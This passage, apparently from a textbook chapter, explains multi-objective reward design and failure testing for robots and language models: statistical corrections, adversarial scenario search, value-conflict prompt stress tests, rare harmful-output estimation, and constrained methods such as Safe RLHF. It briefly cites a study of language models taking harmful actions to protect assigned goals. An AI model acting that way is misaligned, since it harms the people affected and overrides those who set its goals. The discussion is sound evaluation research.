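A standard remedy is the Holm–Bonferroni method, which *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses for its many comparisons. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 60 checks, the smallest must be below 0.05/60, the next below 0.05/59, and so on, and the method stops at the first one that is too large. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it makes real problems in small scenarios easier to miss.

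When runs take little time or compute, the designer can instead retest each scenario flagged in the first round. A false alarm has only a 5% chance of appearing again. The retest has to use only the new runs, because the designer picked these scenarios for their bad results, some of which were bad luck.

Neither remedy justifies dismissing a recorded violation of a critical preference. The statistics concern how often the policy fails. If the car hit a pedestrian once in testing, someone should look at the run, however low the estimated failure rate is.

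### Searching for failing scenarios

A designer can have software search for scenarios instead of listing them in advance. Wu and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent in a realistic simulator to make Interfuser, a driving controller, fail. At each of five steps, the agent made one of two other vehicles keep its lane, change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or brake hard. Its reward rose as the tested car came closer to breaking two requirements at once.

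The five requirements were:

- keeping a safe distance
- leaving enough time before a possible collision
- completing the route
- driving smoothly
- matching the speed of traffic

Many of these depend on one another. A car can keep its distance by stopping, for example, but then it doesn't complete the route.

The study compared two versions of the agent. One added its own two rewards with equal weights, while the other kept them separate and learned to act under many different weightings. Wu and colleagues tested both versions with all ten pairs of requirements on six kinds of road. Each agent trained for 1,200 runs and then produced 100 test runs. The results below are averages over all pairs and roads, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

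| Measure | Weighted sum | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that break a given requirement | 0.561 | 0.595 |
| Severity of those violations | 0.586 | 0.543 |
| Runs that break both requirements | 0.272 | 0.323 |
| Severity of those violations | 0.568 | 0.543 |
| Runs with a collision | 0.438 | 0.452 |

The agent with separate rewards found more violations, while the one with the weighted sum found more severe ones. These differences were statistically significant but small, and the difference in collisions was not significant. Both agents did much better than random search in a pilot study. The agent with separate rewards also produced a wider variety of scenarios.

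The weighted sum did better on more of the effectiveness measures in six of the ten pairs of requirements, and separate rewards did so in the other four. The two versions had similar collision averages, but their results differed widely on some pairs. Compared with the weighted sum, the odds of a collision with separate rewards were about 13 times higher when the requirements were smooth driving and matching traffic speed, but half as high when they were smooth driving and time before a collision.

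The agents caused too few violations of the time-to-collision requirement for Wu and colleagues to compare them. The researchers suggest that Interfuser controls time to collision strictly. But collisions did occur in those tests, and time to collision must be almost zero just before one happens. The scoring may also explain the low count. The study took the shortest time in each step, averaged these times over the run, and counted a violation only if the average was below one second. A run with 0.2 seconds in one step and 4 seconds in each of the other four passes, because its average is 3.24 seconds. The study scored distance the same way, so averaging may have hidden some of the near misses that the search was meant to find.

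Search needs a simulator and can only look for violations of requirements that have a formula. It produces specific runs that engineers can replay, but it doesn't show how often those runs would occur in ordinary traffic. An unsuccessful search doesn't give a bound of 3/n on the failure rate, because the agent chooses the runs instead of drawing them at random.

### Test suites for more than one policy

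Each change to the reward weights produces a new policy, and searching every new policy for failures takes a lot of computation. The failures found for one policy may not be useful for testing the next. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) therefore selects test cases by running several policies on each.

A test case is a starting situation with all later chance events fixed. Its difficulty is the share of policies that fail it, but a case that every policy fails scores zero because it may be impossible. With 15 policies, the highest difficulty is 14/15. To keep the suite varied, the method groups cases by how differently the policies behave and how certain their first action is, then selects only the hardest case in each group.

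The team tested the method on simplified versions of four Atari games. A policy failed a case if its game ended within ten steps. The team selected cases using 15 strong policies, then had 20 others of similar strength play them. For comparison, the team also selected cases that a single policy had failed and at least one other had passed.

| Game | Increase in failure rate, cases from an evolutionary search | Increase in failure rate, cases from an existing test generator |
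|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 23 points | 5 points |
| Breakout | 15 points | 17 points |
| Seaquest | 14 points | 10 points |
| Space Invaders | 6 points | 6 points |

Cases chosen with several policies were harder for the new policies in every game. In another experiment, about 88% of the new policies in Space Invaders also failed cases that one policy had failed, compared with only about 25% in Breakout.

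Sorting the cases into categories also made the Space Invaders suite more varied. The sorted suite covered about 31 different game situations per case, compared with only 2.3 for the 2,500 hardest cases. In Breakout, the sorted suite covered slightly fewer situations than the 2,500 hardest cases. The amount of testing rises in proportion to the number of policies, while the gain in difficulty from each extra policy shrinks.

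The rule against impossible cases can discard real failures on critical preferences. In some settings, only about 40% of the candidate cases were passed by at least one of the 15 policies. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest are impossible. But policies trained on the same reward may share a flaw caused by that reward. If every policy drives too close to roadworks because the distance weight is too low, the method discards the roadworks cases. A designer looking for faults in the reward should keep the cases that every policy fails and have a person check whether success was possible.

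### Comparing behaviour instead of scores

Two policies can earn nearly the same return on every objective and behave very differently. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find such pairs and illustrates it with two versions of the treasure-hunting submarine game. In the Left-Right version, treasures lie on both sides of the starting point, so two policies with similar treasure and travel time may head in opposite directions. In the smooth version, the treasures lie along a single descending curve, so policies with similar returns take similar routes.

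The method starts with a set of policies that make different trade-offs and records 50 runs of each. A neural network turns the states and actions of each run into a point in three-dimensional space, placing similar runs close together. The average of a policy's 50 points represents its behaviour. Two scores, continuity and trustworthiness, then measure whether policies that are neighbours by return are also neighbours by behaviour.

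For N policies and k neighbours, *continuity* is:

C(k) = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

For each policy i, the inner sum covers every policy j that is among the k nearest to i by return but not by behaviour. The rank r(i, j) is j's place when the other policies are ordered from most to least similar to i in behaviour. If k is 2 and one of i's two nearest policies by return ranks seventh by behaviour, it adds 7 − 2 = 5 to the sum. *Trustworthiness* swaps return and behaviour, so it falls when policies behave alike but earn very different returns. Both scores are 1 if the neighbourhoods match.

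| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, Left-Right | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, smooth | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 0.945 | 0.951 |

The scores were similar when the researchers described the submarine's routes by hand instead of using the network. They were 0.57 and 0.50 for Left-Right, and both were 1.00 in the smooth version.

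Hopper's high scores are averages over 160 policies, so they can hide individual pairs that differ a lot. To find these, Mone and colleagues plot the distance in return between neighbouring policies against the distance in behaviour. One pair that stood out, policies 50 and 51, had similar returns, but policy 50 lunged forward with large movements, while policy 51 stayed more upright and moved more smoothly. But the paper's appendix describes policy 50 as keeping its body straight and rarely bending its leg, so the exact difference in gait is unclear. In another pair, policy 83 jumped aggressively and often lost its balance, while policy 84 moved more cautiously. For HalfCheetah, viewers could hardly see any difference between the two policies the researchers chose to inspect.

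The method finds differences between policies but doesn't determine whether they matter. Whether the submarine goes left or right may be unimportant, or the left side may be restricted waters that the designer forgot to include in the reward. Mone and colleagues leave that decision to a person who watches the runs, much as the BIRD raters did with the walking robots. A designer who has tuned weights by hand may already have suitable policies to compare, since each set of weights produced one.

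The method can't detect a flaw that all the policies share, because it flags only differences between them. It can also miss behaviour in rare scenarios, because it averages over 50 runs. A scenario that makes up 5% of runs would appear only two or three times. If two policies differed only in that scenario, the distance between their average points would be about 5% of the distance between their behaviours in it. Recording runs from each scenario separately would avoid this.

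### Prompts in which two principles conflict

For language models, a scenario is a kind of prompt, and other models can write the test prompts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated prompts that make a model choose between two principles. In one example, a user wants a paragraph assuring the company's board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Following the request conflicts with giving sound business advice.

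The researchers started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write a prompt for each. They also produced versions in which the user clearly favours one side, since a neutral question puts little pressure on the model. After removing refusals and incomplete prompts, they had more than 410,000 prompts left.

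Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the prompts. For each prompt, Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). An automated step then placed the twelve answers on the scale. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of these placements. It was calculated for each of the two values, and the larger figure was used. If six models score 6 and six score 2, the disagreement score is 2. The researchers treated 1.5 or more as high disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 prompts, most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

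To see whether disagreement pointed to real problems, the team checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. Three judge models voted on each answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 prompts of each kind, with ambiguous answers counted as failures.

| Prompts | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
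| Random selection | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Unsurprisingly, at least one model fails more often when the answers vary widely. The last column is more informative, because if five very different answers all break the specification, the specification may contradict itself. Zhang and colleagues found such contradictions when they read the cases. More training to follow the same specification would not fix these failures.

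The judges are a weak point. Each pair agreed only about 70% of the time, and one judge, OpenAI's o3, was also among the models under test. On the prompts with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time when a single judge's objection was enough. The method also misses prompts on which all the models make the same mistake. And because the value pairs were random, the number of conflicts is weak evidence of how often users encounter them.

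The prompts need checking too. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses several judge models to discard generated prompts if the two sides don't really conflict, one side is much easier to defend, or the wording favours one side. This filtering suits a study of which value a model prefers, but Zhang and colleagues slanted some of their wording on purpose to see how models respond under pressure.

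Most tests of this kind evaluate a single answer. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) presents the same conflict in settings ranging from a one-token choice to several turns of tool use. It concludes from earlier research that a model's priorities depend on how researchers elicit them. A model that chooses the right principle in a short answer therefore still needs testing on longer tasks.

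### Rare failures in language models

A model can answer the same prompt safely many times and then fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without tricks to get round their safety training. They compared one answer per request, produced by always choosing the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

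| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen look equally safe after one answer to each request, but not after 10,000. The second column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers is judged harmful, so it doesn't show that the models often give harmful answers. It is also reliable only if the judge model is very accurate. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

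Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes too much computation for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then weight each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered model's. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

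*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using the altered model. Its method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It then copies some answers and drops others so that each group has about the same number, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

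Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished answers look ordinary and two look suspicious. The method runs 50 continuations from each group. Each ordinary continuation has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each suspicious one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the suspicious continuations end in a failure and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method sorts the answers, though poor sorting makes it noisier.

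The method counts an answer as a failure when its score passes a threshold. For a policy trained on several rewards, that score should come from the critical objective alone, not from the total reward.

Estimates can be unreliable when failures are extremely rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One method, which searches for inputs that trigger a given output, often found none for the rarest outputs, so its estimates fell to zero. An estimate of zero may therefore mean only that the search found nothing. Another method tended to overestimate the probabilities.

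All these estimates also depend on the prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one wording may not hold for another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this by using the riskiest prompts in a small test set to predict the worst result in a much larger set. The paper tested its forecasts on sets up to 1,000 times larger. The forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble those in the test set, so they can't account for kinds of conflict missing from it.

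## Stating a requirement instead of a weight

If keeping a distance from people is a critical preference, the designer of a delivery robot can state it as a requirement. The robot should arrive on time as often as possible, provided that it keeps its distance in at least 95% of runs. The designer chooses the 95% limit, and the training algorithm finds the weight.

### How a limit sets the weight

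Let v_T be the expected return on the task, v_D the expected reward for keeping a distance, and d the limit. The constrained problem is:

maximise v_T(π) subject to v_D(π) ≥ d

The usual method adds the limit to the objective with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which cannot be negative:

L(π, λ) = v_T(π) + λ(v_D(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ. With a step size of α, the update is:

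λ ← max(0, λ + α(d − v_D(π)))

If the policy falls short of the limit, λ rises. If the policy does better than the limit requires, λ falls, possibly to zero.

While λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The rest, v_T + λv_D, is a weighted sum with weights of 1 and λ.

In the earlier delivery example, policy A scored 0.98 for punctuality and 0.96 for distance, and policy B scored 0.936 and 1.00. Suppose the minimum distance score is 0.98, λ starts at 1 and α is 10. A's weighted sum is 1.940 and B's is 1.936, so training chooses A. A falls 0.02 short of the minimum, so λ rises to 1.2. B now has the higher sum, 2.136 to 2.132, but it exceeds the minimum by 0.02, so λ falls back to 1. The two policies tie at λ = 1.1, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 0.524 (1.1/2.1), but the designer didn't have to find it.

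Training in this example never settles on one policy, because only a mixture of A and B averages exactly 0.98. A smaller α would make λ swing less, but the algorithm would still switch between the two. A designer who saves the policy while the algorithm is on A gets one that breaks the limit. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, notes that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their limits only weakly.

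Like weighted sums, the method can also miss the policy the designer wants. In the earlier example with policies P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (0.4, 0.4), suppose the designer wants the fastest policy with a distance score of at least 0.4. Only Q and R qualify, and R is faster. But no weights lead to R, so Lagrangian training switches between P and Q instead.

### A limit on an average is still an average

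Policy A meets a limit of 0.95 on mean distance-keeping, because its mean is 0.96. The multiplier falls to zero, and distance has no effect on training as long as the mean stays above 0.95. But A keeps its distance only 20% of the time in crowded corridors, which make up 5% of runs. Even a robot that failed in every crowded corridor would meet the limit if it never failed elsewhere, since 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

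Once the mean reaches 0.95, the limit stops punctuality from making up for lost distance, but quiet corridors can still make up for crowded ones. To guarantee 95% in the crowded corridors, a limit on the overall mean would have to be 0.9975.

A limit for each scenario solves this problem directly:

v_D(π, c) ≥ 0.95 for every scenario c

Policy A now fails with 0.20 in crowded corridors, and B passes with 1.00. Each scenario has its own multiplier, which rises only if the policy falls short in that scenario. The designer has to label the scenarios and choose a limit for each. Training also needs enough runs of rare scenarios. An ordinary batch of 100 runs contains only about five crowded corridors, which is too few for a reliable update.

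Sometimes no policy meets every limit. If the designer also required 90% punctuality in crowded corridors, neither A nor B would qualify, and at least one multiplier would keep rising. That rise is a useful warning that a weighted sum doesn't give, because some policy always scores highest, even when none is acceptable.

For a graded reward, such as distance in metres, the designer can limit the probability of a bad outcome. Policies C and D from the previous section had mean closest distances of 2.10 m and 2.00 m, so both would meet a minimum mean of 2 m. Only D would meet a rule that at most 1% of runs may come within half a metre of another vehicle, because C did so in 3 of 100 runs. For a pass-or-fail reward, limiting the probability is the same as limiting the mean.

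A limit on CVaR, the mean of the worst outcomes, also accounts for how bad those outcomes are. The designer has to choose both the limit and the share of outcomes to include. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes that share an input to the model, so that one policy can serve several levels of caution. The main drawback is that training needs many samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the simplest way to train on the worst outcomes discards all the others, which is 95 of every 100 samples when the share is 5%.

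### Putting one objective first

A *lexicographic order* ranks policies by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then their second. If distance comes first, no gain in punctuality can make up for even a small loss in distance.

A large enough weight on the priority objective can reproduce this order if there are finitely many policies. Let δ be the smallest non-zero difference between any two policies on the priority objective, and let M be the largest difference on the other objective. Any weight w greater than M/δ is enough, because a policy that is worse by at least δ on the priority objective loses more than M from its total and can gain at most M from the other objective. For A and B, w has to exceed 0.044/0.04 = 1.1.

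If policies can vary continuously, δ may be zero, and there may be no finite weight that works. In the earlier reservoir example, the best trade-offs between power and irrigation lie on a quarter circle. The lexicographic choice with irrigation first is irrigation 1 and power 0. A weight of 100 on irrigation gives irrigation of about 0.99995 and power of about 0.01. Larger weights get closer to the lexicographic choice, but no finite weight reaches it.

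In this case most people would prefer the weighted sum, because the strict order gives up all the power to gain the last 0.00005 of irrigation. A robot that put distance strictly first might never leave its charging station. Practical versions of the strict order therefore treat small differences as ties or stop improving the priority objective once it is good enough. The designer has to choose the tolerance or threshold.

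A more common difficulty is that M varies between tasks. Suppose a robot loses 20 points for trying a kerb it can't climb and one point for each metre it drives on a lawn. It correctly drives across 10 metres of lawn to avoid the kerb, but if the lawn is 30 metres wide, it tries the kerb.

Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, studied this problem with robots whose policies generate several possible paths. They left the trained policies unchanged and adjusted the paths instead. Let g be the cost with priority, such as the risk at a kerb, and f the other cost, such as driving on grass. Each update moves a path in the direction opposite to ∇f + λ∇g, where ∇ denotes the gradient. The multiplier is:

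λ = max(0, (φ − ∇f · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖²)

Here φ is the rate at which g has to fall. If lowering f already lowers g fast enough, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is just large enough to make g fall at that rate, at least for small steps. The software recalculates λ at every update and then discards candidate paths one priority at a time.

They tested the method on 60 simulated deliveries, repeated three times. For comparison, they tried 12 weighted-sum settings on seven of the deliveries and ran the best three on the full set. The table gives averages per repeat.

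| Method | Deliveries completed | Lawn driven per trip | Trips that avoided the lawn | Failures at a step or kerb | Distance driven per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.2 m |
| Weighted sum, three settings | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 m | 22.3–23.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 m |
| Priority order | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 49.3 | 2.0 | 36.9 m |

The priority order did better on both costs and completed more deliveries, but the robot drove about 9 metres farther per trip. In three of the 180 runs, the robot drove into a dead end because the steering accounts for only the nearby part of the route.

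When the costs stay on a similar scale, a fixed weight can work as well as a priority order. In tasks where a robot arm carried objects, a tuned weighted sum performed about the same as the priority order. Jia and How then used a simpler task to see how much tuning each method needs. An arm had to move a rod past six obstacles along a requested route, and avoiding contact took priority. They varied the step size, which sets how strongly each update pushes the path towards the requested route. The table shows the success rates.

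| Setting | Step size 8 | Step size 16 | Step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 95.6% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Fixed weight 1 | 100% | 93.3% | 55.6% |
| Fixed weight 10 | 89.4% | 77.2% | 52.8% |

The best fixed weight was 1 at the smallest step size but 0.1 at the largest, where a weight of 1 succeeded only 55.6% of the time. Jia and How claim that the priority order is more stable here, not that its mean success is higher. It gave the same success rate in all three repeats, while some fixed weights varied by several points. But keeping the weight at 0.1 would never have left a designer more than 7 points behind.

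Results can be much more sensitive to the weights when there are three priorities. In a small two-dimensional task, the priorities were to avoid walls, then avoid lawns, then keep the path short. Only five of 20 weighted-sum settings avoided all wall collisions. A wall weight of 30 and a lawn weight of 3 worked about as well as the priority order, but when the lawn weight was 10, the path entered a wall in 189 of 200 runs.

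The priority order has its own settings, which Jia and How chose: a constant for how fast the priority cost must fall, a tolerance for each stage of selection and a maximum change per update. The constant was 1 for the deliveries, 10 for carrying objects and 0.25 for the step-size test. In the obstacle task, any value from 0.1 to 1,000 gave full success at a fixed step size, so the constant, at least, doesn't need precise tuning there.

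### Protecting the worst objective

A *max-min* rule scores each run or answer by its lowest reward, so improving the other rewards doesn't raise the score. It is closely related to Chebyshev scalarisation, which counts only the largest weighted shortfall. The designer doesn't need to set weights but must put all the rewards on a common scale, which can have the same effect as weighting them.

The max-min rule can be overcautious. It ranks an answer with rewards of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 above one with 0.49, 1 and 1, although almost everyone would prefer the second. It also treats all objectives alike, so it chooses delivery policy A over B even if distance is critical, as the earlier ranking by worst result did.

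Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, compared max-min with several other rules, including a softer version:

score = Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to e^(−Rᵢ/T)

Low rewards count for more, and the temperature T controls how much more. With T = 0.5, the answer with 0.49, 1 and 1 scores 0.70 and beats the uniform answer, which scores 0.50. With T = 0.1, it scores 0.496 and loses. At this lower temperature, an answer with 0.49, 0.7 and 0.7 scores 0.53, more than the one with 0.49, 1 and 1, even though it is no better on any objective and worse on two. A designer who replaces the weights with a temperature still has to tune a number, and the temperature is harder to interpret than the weights.

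Williams trained separate preference models for about a dozen principles, such as factuality and toxicity, and combined their scores under each rule. On GPT-2-medium, a small language model, all the rules clearly beat a single preference model, but the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise. GPT-4-Turbo judged which answers were better overall, so the test didn't show whether max-min protected the worst objective.

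Williams also fitted the weights of the weighted sum to human choices. The principle against sycophancy received a negative weight because people tended to prefer the more flattering answers. Williams suggests that a designer could set that weight to zero or make it positive, which would mean setting a weight by hand again.

### Limits for language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied Lagrangian training to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also labelled each one safe or unsafe. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall ranking. The team used the separate rankings and safety labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model in which a score above zero means an answer is unsafe.

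Safe RLHF aims for every answer to have a cost of zero or less. This is difficult to guarantee for all possible answers with reinforcement learning, so the method limits the mean cost instead. At each training step, helpfulness has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harmlessness has a weight of λ/(1 + λ), where λ changes with the recent mean cost.

They compared this method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. The low and high weights favoured one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the changing weight. The theory suggests a well-chosen fixed weight should often do almost as well, so the advantage may come from changing the weight during training, or from reaching a value between those they tested.

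After three rounds of training, human annotators judged 2.45% of answers to the team's test prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. Each round also used new annotations, and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the limit alone.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limit on mean cost has the same flaw as the robot's limit on mean distance. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the mean is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. The paper calls this *safety compensation*.

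The method replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). The two costs become 0 and 5, so the very safe answer can no longer offset the unsafe one. The table compares the two methods on two small models.

| Model and training | Mean cost | Answers within the limit | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, limit on the mean | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
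| Alpaca-7B, limit on each answer | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, limit on the mean | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, limit on each answer | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With a limit of zero on the mean, Llama easily met the requirement, but nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe by the same measure. The new method reduced that share to less than a tenth, and average helpfulness was slightly higher than before training. But the first two columns come from the cost model used in training. On a mostly different set of prompts, GPT-4 was much stricter and judged more than a quarter of the new method's answers unsafe.

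The penalty in this method only rises, and the team capped it to keep training under control. Once the penalty reaches the cap, the method again trades helpfulness against unsafe answers at a fixed rate. The designer chooses the cap, along with two scale factors that keep the model from producing meaningless text that scores well.

Later methods change what the limit applies to:

- *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, so the designer has to choose a suitable reference.
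- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims for a guarantee that the trained model probably meets its limit, so the designer has to decide how confident to be.
- *MultiRisk* (2025) sets limits on two safety risks and a measure of uncertainty, so the designer has to choose three numbers.

### Resolving conflicts while keeping the weights

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that keeps the user's weights but changes how training handles conflicts between objectives. "Reward-free" means that it learns directly from pairs of answers, without a reward model. For each objective, one answer in a pair is labelled as better, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. In 60% of the paper's 92,858 pairs of summaries, the summary labelled better for quality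 was labelled worse for conciseness.

RACO first averages the objectives' gradients using the user's weights. It then looks for a nearby direction that further improves the objective that would otherwise improve least. A correction radius c, between 0 and 1, limits how far this direction can be from the weighted average. Finally, RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for that objective. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction would use 0.3 and 0.7, the cap reduces the 0.7 to 0.2.

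Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the method can converge only to points where the gradient of the original weighted loss is zero. The correction changes the path the method takes and may change which of these points it reaches, but the weights still determine what those points are.

The team compared RACO on safety with two other methods that also take weights as input. GPT-5.1 picked the better answer in each comparison, prioritizing harmlessness. The table shows RACO's win rates against both methods for three of the four models.

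| Weight on helpfulness | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Gemma3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.9%, 78.9% | 57.8%, 43.4% | 47.6%, 45.8% |
| 0.5 | 50.6%, 59.0% | 64.5%, 49.4% | 48.8%, 47.0% |
| 0.8 | 53.0%, 66.3% | 53.6%, 54.2% | 54.8%, 63.9% |

RACO won most of these comparisons, but it lost four of six on Gemma. The percentages are consistent with 166 judgements per comparison. That would give a margin of error of about 8 points, so many of the results are close to a tie.

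All six losses in the table came when harmlessness had at least half the weight. Chen and colleagues explain that at high harmlessness weights, RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a much larger gain in helpfulness, while the judge put harmlessness first. A critical preference rules out this kind of trade-off, though it may be sensible between ordinary objectives.

The user still chooses the weights, and the designer also has to choose c. After testing several values, the team set c to 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.8 for the base models.

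### Choosing from finished policies

Chen and colleagues also trained models at five weights from 0.2 to 0.8 and plotted the results. A designer can postpone the decision by training several policies this way and asking the people responsible to choose one. They can then compare actual results instead of guessing what a weight will do.

The designer still decides which weights to try, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. If the designer uses weighted sums, policies like R will never be in the set.

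The choice also depends on which results people see. People who see only the overall returns of the delivery policies could reasonably choose A, but they will probably choose B if they also see that A keeps its distance in only 20% of crowded runs. They have to decide what is acceptable, though they don't have to name a limit.

### Whether the tuning has only moved

A practitioner might reply that all these methods just move the hand-tuning elsewhere, and the settings for Safe RLHF support this. After the first round, Dai and colleagues changed the limit on mean cost from 0 to −3 and the step size for the multiplier from 0.01 to 0.04. They also changed the starting multiplier from 1 to 0.5 and then back to 1.

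Still, a required percentage is easier to justify than a weight. People who know nothing about the algorithm can discuss whether a robot should keep its distance in 95% of crowded trips, and a tester can check whether it does, but they can't do the same for a weight of 1.1.

With a limit, the weight λ also adjusts when another reward changes scale. If an engineer multiplies the punctuality reward by 20, the tie between A and B moves from λ = 1.1 to λ = 22. A fixed weight of 1.2, which used to select B, now selects A without warning. With a limit of 0.95 in crowded corridors, λ rises until the robot keeps its distance again.

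These advantages depend on the limit having a meaning outside training. In Safe RLHF, a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, but a cost of −3 is only a point on the cost model's learned scale. A designer would have to choose a limit like −3 much as they would a weight, by training a model and looking at its answers.
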